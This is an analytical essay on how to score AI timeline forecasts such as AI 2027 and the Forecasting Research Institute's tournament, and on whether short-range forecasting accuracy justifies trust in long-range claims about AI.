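Until August 2026, the AI Futures Project hadn't decided whether its dates allowed for governments or companies deliberately slowing AI down. Its supplementary material implied that they did, while some of its forecasters assumed the opposite. The group then announced that all its forecasts would from then on assume progress "as fast as is technically feasible". It thinks this is more informative than guessing how much people will choose to slow AI down.

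The decision makes comparisons with older dates harder. A forecast that assumes maximum speed should be earlier than one that allows for delays, even if the forecaster's beliefs haven't changed. So some of the difference between a forecaster's April and August dates could come from the new definition, unless that forecaster had already assumed maximum speed.

It also changes what counts as a miss. Suppose a forecaster gives SAR a 60% chance of arriving by the end of 2027 if nobody slows down. She thinks there is a 30% chance of a serious slowdown, which would cut the chance of SAR to 20%. Her overall probability is then 0.7 × 60% + 0.3 × 20%, or 48%.

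| By the end of 2027 | Effect on the conditional forecast | Effect on the overall forecast |
|---|---|---|
| No slowdown, no SAR | Miss, ratio of 2.5 against it | Miss, ratio of 1.9 against it |
| Slowdown, no SAR | No result | Miss, ratio of 1.9 against it |
| No slowdown, SAR arrives | Hit | Hit |

The ratios compare her with a sceptic who was almost certain that SAR wouldn't arrive. The conditional forecast is riskier if companies press ahead and carries no risk if they stop. If the leading laboratories paused training for most of 2027, the November forecast would have no result, and neither side could fairly count it in its favour.

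Short or partial pauses are harder to score. A two-week pause in training doesn't excuse a forecast that is two years too early. A pause by one company may not delay the milestone if a competitor is only a month or two behind. One reasonable rule is to extend the deadline by however long the pause delayed the leading company. A three-month delay would move the November deadline to the end of March 2028. If there were still no SAR by then, the miss would count in full.

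Progress is never literally "as fast as is technically feasible", because companies always face permits, security rules and limited money. A forecaster could therefore use that condition to excuse any miss. The November version, which assumes "no substantial deliberate slowdown", is easier to check, though the authors would have to define "substantial" before the end of 2027.

A slowdown would support the fast view if companies paused because their systems had begun to automate research faster than anyone could supervise, even though the forecast would no longer apply. A pause after an ordinary security failure or under political pressure would be little evidence for or against either view. The forecasters could keep most of the value of a track record by publishing together the probabilities of a slowdown, of SAR without one and of SAR with one. Each year's events would then test at least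 two of these probabilities, whatever the companies did.

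## Whether short-range accuracy carries over to long-range claims

If AI 2027 gave such probabilities and they scored well for several years, it would have a good short-range record. How much that record should affect a reader's trust in the paper's claims about 2035 or 2050 would depend on whether the skill behind it still works over much longer periods.

### Counting an event and a score

Once a reader has revised her views in light of an event, the fact that a forecaster predicted it is further evidence only about his judgement. That evidence matters if his long-range claim rests partly on things she can't check. For example, Kokotajlo's time at OpenAI may have given him a sense of which research problems are hard.

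Suppose a reader starts with a credence of 20% in the fast view, and coding agents then improve quickly. If that outcome is 1.5 times as likely under the fast view as under the gradual view, her credence rises to 27%. A forecaster who predicted the improvement also endorses the fast view. She thinks someone with good long-range judgement would endorse it with a probability of 0.6 if it were true and 0.4 if it were false, and anyone else would be equally likely to endorse it either way. His success raises her estimate that he has good long-range judgement from 30% to 60%. (These values, like the other assumed ones below, are illustrations.)

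1. At 30%, his endorsement has a likelihood ratio of (0.3 × 0.6 + 0.7 × 0.5)/(0.3 × 0.4 + 0.7 × 0.5), or 1.13. It would take her from 27% to 30%.
2. At 60%, the same calculation gives 1.27, which takes her from 27% to 32%.
3. The score itself has therefore added between two and three percentage points.

She would count the same evidence twice if she multiplied her odds by 1.5 because agents had improved, and by 1.5 again because events had confirmed the forecaster's theory. That would put her at 36% before she considered his endorsement.

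Even the rise from 30% to 60% is too large if he predicted the improvement only because he holds the fast view. His correct prediction then mostly shows that the fast view implied the outcome, which the first ratio of 1.5 already accounts for. If Narayanan had also predicted the improvement, his endorsement of the gradual view would gain about as much weight, and the two gains would roughly cancel.

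In *Experts*, the philosopher Alvin Goldman (2001) considers a more general version of the reader's problem. He asks how a novice can choose between two experts who contradict each other when she has no opinion on the subject, or none she trusts. He compares her to a juror who hears two conflicting eyewitnesses. The juror didn't see the crime, but can still find out whether each witness was there and how good their eyesight is.

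A forecaster's track record is a real check on their reliability, and a novice can use it without understanding AI. But short-range accuracy may not carry over to claims about 2040, just as a witness who passes an eye test may still have seen very little in a dark street. Goldman counts the ability to find true answers to new questions within a subject as part of expertise. People who cite track records and people who dismiss them therefore disagree largely about whether next year's benchmark scores and the economy of 2045 belong to the same subject.

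Agreement between several forecasters can lead to another kind of double counting. Kokotajlo, Lifland and Larsen worked on the same scenario, so their agreement is weaker evidence than the same conclusion from three people working independently. Coady, in *When experts disagree*, accepts Goldman's point that a novice who simply "goes by the numbers" will often go wrong, but he argues that experts who aren't independent can sometimes add something to each other's testimony. That seems right here, since Lifland could have rejected Kokotajlo's reasoning and didn't, but his support is much weaker evidence than a second independent forecast.

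### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute has tried to find out whether accurate short-range forecasters hold particular long-range beliefs. Its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament ran from June to October 2022. The 169 participants included superforecasters and experts on AI, climate change, nuclear war or pandemics. The institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* reports that the median expert gave a 20% chance of a global catastrophe by 2100 and a 6% chance of human extinction, while the median superforecaster gave 9% and 1%. The groups disagreed most about AI, and few people changed their minds, although the organisers paid participants for persuading others.

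No group of participants was clearly the most accurate on the short-range questions. By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that superforecasters and experts were almost equally accurate. The most and least accurate groups of participants were only 0.18 standard deviations apart, a difference that chance could easily explain. A comparison sample of educated members of the public did far worse, scoring at about the 3rd percentile of participants.

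Individual participants also failed to beat two simple algorithms, one that predicted no change and one that extended the current trend, partly because many questions concerned unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, which was perhaps enough to beat the no-change algorithm but not the trend-extending one.

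Short-range accuracy had almost no correlation with estimates of any of the risks by 2100. The AI Digest survey gave a similar result for timelines. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* reports that people who expected human-level AI sooner were no better at forecasting benchmarks.

These correlations are weak evidence that no connection exists. If all 169 people were in the calculation, the standard error would be about 0.08, so sampling error could make a correlation of up to about 0.15 measure as zero. Luck in the scores also weakens the measured correlation. If real skill accounted for 30% of the variation in scores, the measured correlation would be only about 55% of the true one, so a true correlation of 0.25 could have gone unnoticed.

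The questions also covered subjects as different as bioweapons and the price of hydrogen, so a participant who understood AI unusually well had few chances to show it. And the participants were probably too similar in skill. Height hardly predicts who scores most among professional basketball players, because nearly all of them are tall. The tournament likewise attracted people who were much more skilled than the public. About half of the experts dropped out, compared with about a fifth of the superforecasters, which may have narrowed the range of skill further.

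A correlation between short-range accuracy and long-range risk estimates also doesn't show whether short-range accuracy carries over. Suppose the true risk is 5%, good short-range forecasters all estimate about 5%, and half of the bad ones estimate 1% while the other half estimate 9%. Skill carries over perfectly, yet both groups have the same average estimate, so the correlation is zero. A better sign of carry-over would be that accurate forecasters agree with each other more closely than inaccurate ones do, though they could also agree because they share a mistake.

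The tournament makes it hard for anyone to claim that good forecasters in general agree with them about 2100, but it doesn't show that short-range skill is useless for long-range questions.

### The tournament's four AI questions

The two groups did differ clearly on AI. Both underestimated its progress, and the superforecasters underestimated it more.

| Question | Experts' probability for the outcome | Superforecasters' probability | Ratio for the experts |
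|---|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% | 2.3 |
| MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% | 3.5 |
| QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% | 2.2 |
| Gold-medal performance at the Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% | 3.7 |

If the four results were independent, the ratios would multiply to about 65, and someone who had trusted the two groups equally on near-term AI progress would end up 98% confident in the experts. But all four results depended on how quickly language models improved. If they count as one surprise, the ratio is only between about 2 and 4, and the same person would end up between 68% and 79% confident. Counting the three benchmarks as one surprise and the Olympiad as another gives a ratio of about 10.

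The smaller figures seem closer to the truth, because forecasters who expected in 2022 that language models would improve slowly would have been wrong about all four questions for that one reason. The experts also lead only because the superforecasters did worse. Someone who had given even odds to each outcome would have beaten the experts by 31 to 1, by the same arithmetic that gives 65 to 1.

On climate technology, the experts were less accurate than the superforecasters. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024, and the superforecasters expected $4.50. It cost $7.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, whereas the experts had predicted 0.60 million and the superforecasters 0.32 million. Specialists in both fields expected more of their own technology than generalists did, but only the AI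 specialists were more accurate as a result. The experts in the two fields were presumably different people, so the results don't reflect a single group's bias. Still, trusting whoever expected faster technical change would have worked for AI but not for carbon capture.

The AI results support the experts' picture of near-term AI progress over the superforecasters'. They also weaken the argument sceptics sometimes make that superforecasters deserve particular trust about AI because of their general record. But neither group represented the fast view or the gradual view, and both views allow for rapid technical progress. The results are also weak evidence about extinction by 2100, because a person can expect rapid progress and still think the resulting systems will be easy to control.

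One question closer to the long-range dispute is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by 2030 that AGI exists. Superforecasters put the chance at 1% and experts put it at 9%. If he does, the result will favour the experts by 9 to 1, but if he doesn't, it will favour the superforecasters by only 1.09 to 1.

### Discounting a score

Estimating a forecaster's long-range skill from a short-range score requires two downward adjustments, the first of which is for luck. Let *s* be how far the forecaster's score is above the average, measured in standard deviations of real short-range skill. Scores vary more than skill does because they also reflect luck. The reliability *R* is the share of the variance in scores that comes from real skill, so the forecaster's expected short-range skill is *R* × *s* above the average.

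The second discount is for the change of horizon. If ρ is the correlation between real short-range skill and real long-range skill, then:

expected long-range skill = *s* × *R* × ρ

The formula assumes that short-range and long-range skill both follow bell curves. If the score's reliability is 0.4 and the correlation between the two skills is 0.3, roughly one forecaster in ten would score at least 2 units above average. A forecaster who scores exactly 2 units above average has an expected short-range skill 0.8 units above average, at about the 79th percentile. His expected long-range skill is 0.24 units above average, at about the 59th percentile. If he disagrees about 2050 with someone whose score was average, there is about a 57% chance that he is the better long-range forecaster.

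| Reliability | Correlation between the two skills | Expected long-range skill after a score of 2 | Percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.04 | 52nd |
| 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.24 | 59th |
| 0.8 | 0.7 | 1.12 | 87th |

Scores measure skill more reliably when they cover more questions. If skill accounted for 2% of the variation in scores on a single question, the reliability over *n* independent questions would be 0.02*n*/(1 + 0.02(*n* − 1)), or 0.17 for ten questions, 0.44 for 38 and 0.67 for 100. Questions whose outcomes share a cause add less reliability than independent ones, so a score on AI 2027's several dozen early forecasts could be only as reliable as a score on ten independent questions.

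Asking more short-range questions cannot raise the correlation between short-range and long-range accuracy. Nobody has measured that correlation for AI, because nobody can score long-range claims until they come due. The Forecasting Research Institute plans to compare its participants' accuracy on questions that resolve in 2024, 2030 and 2050. Until then, a reader has to guess the correlation from other subjects, and that guess largely determines how much a short-range record should shift trust in long-range claims.

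### "What 2026 Looks Like"

In 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT's release, Kokotajlo published a blog post describing how AI might develop in each year from 2022 to 2026. People mention his forecasting record mainly because of this post. It covered both technology and its effects on society, so it can also be used to test whether accuracy on one subject carries over to another.

*Evaluating “What 2026 Looks Like” So Far* (2025) grades 35 predictions for the first three years.

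| Year | Right | Partly right or ambiguous | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 7 | 1 | 1 |
| 2023 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| 2024 | 7 | 4 | 5 |
| Total | 19 | 9 | 7 |

This is a very good result for a scenario that Kokotajlo offered as only one way things could go. One of its most impressive predictions was that the largest training run by 2024 would use about 5 × 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. A reader pointed out that xAI's Grok-2 had used about 3 × 10²⁵. Every prediction the grader marked as wrong was at least speculative, so Kokotajlo hadn't missed anything that experts generally expected.

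The grades are rough, however. The grader spent about an hour on them, relied mostly on intuition, and changed several after showing them to Lifland, who was working with Kokotajlo. The share of correct predictions fell from 78% for 2022 to 44% for 2024. The grader had expected a decline, and the sample is small. But if accuracy fell that much between the first year and the third, a good three-year record doesn't justify much confidence in predictions for the fifteenth year.

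Kokotajlo's technical predictions did better than his social ones. He expected the hype to fade in 2024 as chatbots ran out of new users, and he expected new factories to ease the chip shortage. He also predicted that the internet would split into separate political camps. In a reply to the grader, he suggested that Elon Musk's purchase of Twitter and Donald Trump's launch of Truth Social might partly fit, but he conceded that many left-wing users had stayed on Twitter. Narayanan and Kapoor judged more harshly that his social predictions mostly pointed in the wrong direction. According to AI as Normal Technology, he accepted that judgement on a podcast with one of them.

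Their explanation is that social effects emerge from how people and technology interact, so knowledge of the technology isn't enough to predict them. Most observers didn't foresee how common AI companions would become, while the widely predicted use of AI to manipulate elections hasn't happened. If this explanation is right, the correlation in the formula can be low even when the forecaster, year and technology stay the same and only the subject changes.

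The fast view combines technical and social claims. Kokotajlo's record is some reason to trust his opinion on when AI will be able to do research, but much less reason to trust the scenario's account of what follows, in which AI automates most of the economy by about 2029.

The gradual view has a similar problem, since it is mainly about society. Narayanan and Kapoor call the effects of AI three to five years ahead "anyone's guess", so they can hardly use a forecasting record to ask for trust about the 2040s. They can reply that they predict only the pace of change, and that earlier technologies spread slowly. Readers can assess that historical argument without knowing how often either author has been right.

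Kokotajlo's advantage over other forecasters may also have shrunk. Part of his skill was taking AI seriously when few people did and then making fairly simple extrapolations, which many more people now make. He recalls that people he knew at OpenAI and Anthropic found his 2021 post about right, although it would have seemed wild to outsiders. He also considers AI 2027 more speculative than that post because it has to describe an intelligence explosion.

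### Forecasters who became known because they were right

Astral Codex Ten's introduction to AI 2027 opens with Kokotajlo's 2021 post and the claim that he "got it all right", then lists exceptions. He expected the United States to restrict chip exports to China in mid-2024 and AI to beat people at the board game Diplomacy in 2025. The restrictions came in late 2022, and AI won at Diplomacy that same year. He also predicted a rise in AI propaganda that never came. Because he expected the first two events too late, it is harder to accuse him of exaggerating the speed of AI.

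But most of those readers heard about the post because it had turned out well, and a writer is unlikely to introduce a new scenario by pointing to an old one that failed. Suppose twenty people wrote such scenarios in 2021, and each had a 10% chance of doing this well by luck. The chance that at least one of them would do so is 88%. With only three writers, it is 27%. Few people outside the field were thinking about language models in 2021, so the real number of detailed scenarios was probably closer to three. Luck is therefore a weaker explanation for Kokotajlo's success than it would be for a win in a large contest.

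The formula accounts for selection if the reader applies it to the whole pool of forecasters. Among a thousand people, the highest score will typically be about 3.2 standard deviations above the average. With a reliability of 0.4, that score is about 5.1 in the units used above, of which about 2 is real skill and 3.1 is luck. The winner is therefore probably among the best few per cent at short-range forecasts. If the correlation is 0.3, their expected long-range skill is 0.6, at about the 73rd percentile.

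Goldman distinguishes experts from people who only have a reputation for expertise. A successful forecast can create such a reputation quickly. Astral Codex Ten connects the post with OpenAI's decision to hire Kokotajlo about a year later, when only the first year or so of his predictions could have been checked. The introduction also says that the AI 2027 team doesn't expect to be as lucky a second time.

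Whether good forecasters seem to give high or low estimates of AI risk can depend on which forecasters are counted. In the tournament, superforecasters gave lower estimates than the experts did. But a reader of the Forecasting Research Institute announcement noted that some of the best performers in a 2023 forecasting contest, including the team Samotsvety and the site Metaculus, gave higher estimates than the average superforecaster. The reader warned that the sample was tiny and that the forecasters belonged to overlapping communities.

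### Forecasts over 10 and 25 years

Good evidence about the accuracy of long-range forecasts is scarce. In *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, written for the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, Muehlhauser (2019) looked for past forecasts of ten years or more and found it difficult to learn much from them. People on both sides of the debate over whether long-range forecasting is possible mostly argued from anecdotes, listing either a few forecasts that looked prescient or a few that had failed badly.

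Many of the old forecasts were too vague to grade. One from 1964 said that by 2000 automation would have advanced to "sophisticated, high-IQ machines". Chess computers might meet that description, or it might require a machine that does well at everything. Forecasters rarely gave probabilities, and there was usually no simple baseline to compare their forecasts with. The tournaments where superforecasters built their reputations don't supply the missing long-range evidence, because most of their questions covered only one to six months.

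The most relevant study is *Long‐range subjective‐probability forecasts of slow‐motion variables in world politics*, by Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2024). In 1988 and 1997, Tetlock asked small groups of forecasters for probabilities over 5, 10 and 25 years, and by 2022 he could grade nearly all of the answers. Both groups forecast which countries would declare themselves nuclear powers, and the 1997 group also forecast where borders would change or regions break away.

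Specialists in nuclear proliferation beat other well-educated forecasters, with an average Brier score of 0.034 against 0.057 (lower is better). When they gave an event more than a 50% chance, they were wrong 23% of the time, compared with 45% for the others. On 25-year forecasts, the specialists' average score of 0.05 was still much better than the 0.12 they would have got by always predicting no change. Specialists in border disputes scored 0.097, slightly worse than the non-specialists' 0.092, and errors on border questions grew with time about two and a half times as fast as errors on proliferation questions.

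Tetlock and colleagues conclude that accuracy decays more slowly for forecasters who do well early on. This is the best available evidence that short-range success carries over, but it comes from two subjects and few people. Thirteen forecasters took part in 1988, including four nuclear specialists, and 34 took part in 1997, including 11 nuclear specialists. They spent about a minute on each country, and 65% of their answers were zero.

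Some of the carry-over also comes from overlap between the questions. A forecast that a country will become a nuclear power within 25 years comes true if it does so within five. Pakistan's 1998 tests therefore counted as a hit at all three horizons for anyone who had predicted them in 1997. North Korea's first test followed in 2006, and no other country on the list became a declared nuclear power by 2022. All the changes in the 1997 group's 25-year test thus came in the first nine years. AI's effects in the 2040s would be much harder to forecast if most of the important changes came late.

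The study also asked about nuclear war, over periods of up to a century.

| Chance of nuclear weapons in combat, from 1997 | Proliferation specialists | Others |
|---|---|---|
| Within 10 years | 5% | 13% |
| Within 25 years | 11% | 18% |
| Within 50 years | 29% | 30% |
| Within 100 years | 40% | 42% |

Nobody used a nuclear weapon, and the specialists had the better record. But both groups gave nearly the same probabilities for 50 and 100 years, so their record can't show which long-range estimate to believe. The 25 years without nuclear war favour the specialists by only 0.89/0.82, or about 1.09 to 1. If a nuclear war had broken out before 2022, the non-specialists would have led by about 1.6 to 1. Tetlock and colleagues warn that the best forecasters could always lose their standing because of one ill-timed nuclear war.

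They also suggest that the skill that wins short tournaments may be a handicap over long periods. Someone who does well by assuming that current patterns will continue may be the last to expect a sudden break. Among AI forecasters, this would hurt those who expect gradual progress if an intelligence explosion came, and those who expect fast progress if the trends in computing power that had made their forecasts accurate were to end. The correlation in the formula could then be negative.

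### The case for carrying a record over, and the reply

People who think records should carry over can point to the nuclear specialists' reasoning. In 1997, one of them explained that many states could build a bomb but that powerful forces deterred most of them. The forecaster thought South Asia and North Korea were exceptions, because nationalism there outweighed sanctions, and that North Korea was 5 to 10 years from a bomb. It tested one nine years later. The same understanding of motives and obstacles helped in forecasting the 1998 tests in South Asia, North Korea's 2006 test and the later years in which no new country tested a bomb. A record based on understanding causes should therefore remain a reason for trust as long as those causes keep operating.

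AI 2027 could make a similar claim. If its early forecasts succeeded because they rested on a correct understanding of how computing power and better algorithms produce more general ability, that understanding should still be useful in 2030. Good forecasting habits might carry over too. A forecaster who has learned that events he calls 70% likely happen about 70% of the time may be less tempted to overstate his confidence about 2040.

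Another such habit is giving consistent probabilities for different periods, which readers can check without waiting for an outcome. If an event has a constant yearly probability *f*, the probability that it happens within *T* years is 1 − (1 − *f*)ᵀ. A constant 3% yearly chance that AI will automate AI research therefore means a 60% chance over thirty years. Someone who gives 3% for next year but 10% for the next thirty years needs to explain why the yearly chance will fall. In Tetlock and colleagues' study, most people raised their probabilities too little as the period grew, and the nuclear specialists came closest to the correct calculation.

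Tetlock and colleagues add that giving a good record no weight at all requires certainty that some break with the past has made it worthless. Few sceptics could justify that much certainty. But they have a good case for giving the record only limited weight, because a long-range claim usually contains a step that the short-range record never tested. Suppose a reader thinks the fast view requires both that current trends continue until AI can do most research tasks and that automated research then accelerates instead of running into diminishing returns. She gives the first a probability of 60% and the second, if the first happens, 40%, so her credence in the fast view is 24%. An excellent record on trends might raise the 60% to 90% and her credence to 36%, but even a perfect record could not raise her credence above 40%, because it would leave her estimate for the second step unchanged.

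Supporters of the gradual view also have to assume that organisations, which have been slow to adopt weak and unreliable AI, will be nearly as slow to adopt AI that can do a whole job unaided. Correct forecasts about the slow adoption of today's products test that assumption only a little.

A forecaster's habits are also an uncertain basis for trusting long-range claims. People learn calibration from feedback, and a forecaster who has practised on hundreds of questions about next month has had no feedback on questions about 2045. He may know that he should be less confident about 2045 but not how much less.

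A reader who accepts most of the case for carry-over can still give a forecasting record limited weight. Suppose she thinks a forecaster with good long-range judgement would endorse the fast view with probability 0.7 if it were true and 0.3 if it were false, while one without it would endorse the view with probability 0.5 either way. An excellent record raises her estimate that a forecaster has such judgement from 30% to 70%. The likelihood ratio for his endorsement then rises from 1.27 to 1.78, a factor of about 1.4, which would raise her credence in the fast view from 20% to 26%. If she thinks short-range skill doesn't carry over at all, the factor is 1. These factors apply only after she has updated on the events themselves, and only to the extent that his record is better than that of the people who disagree with him.
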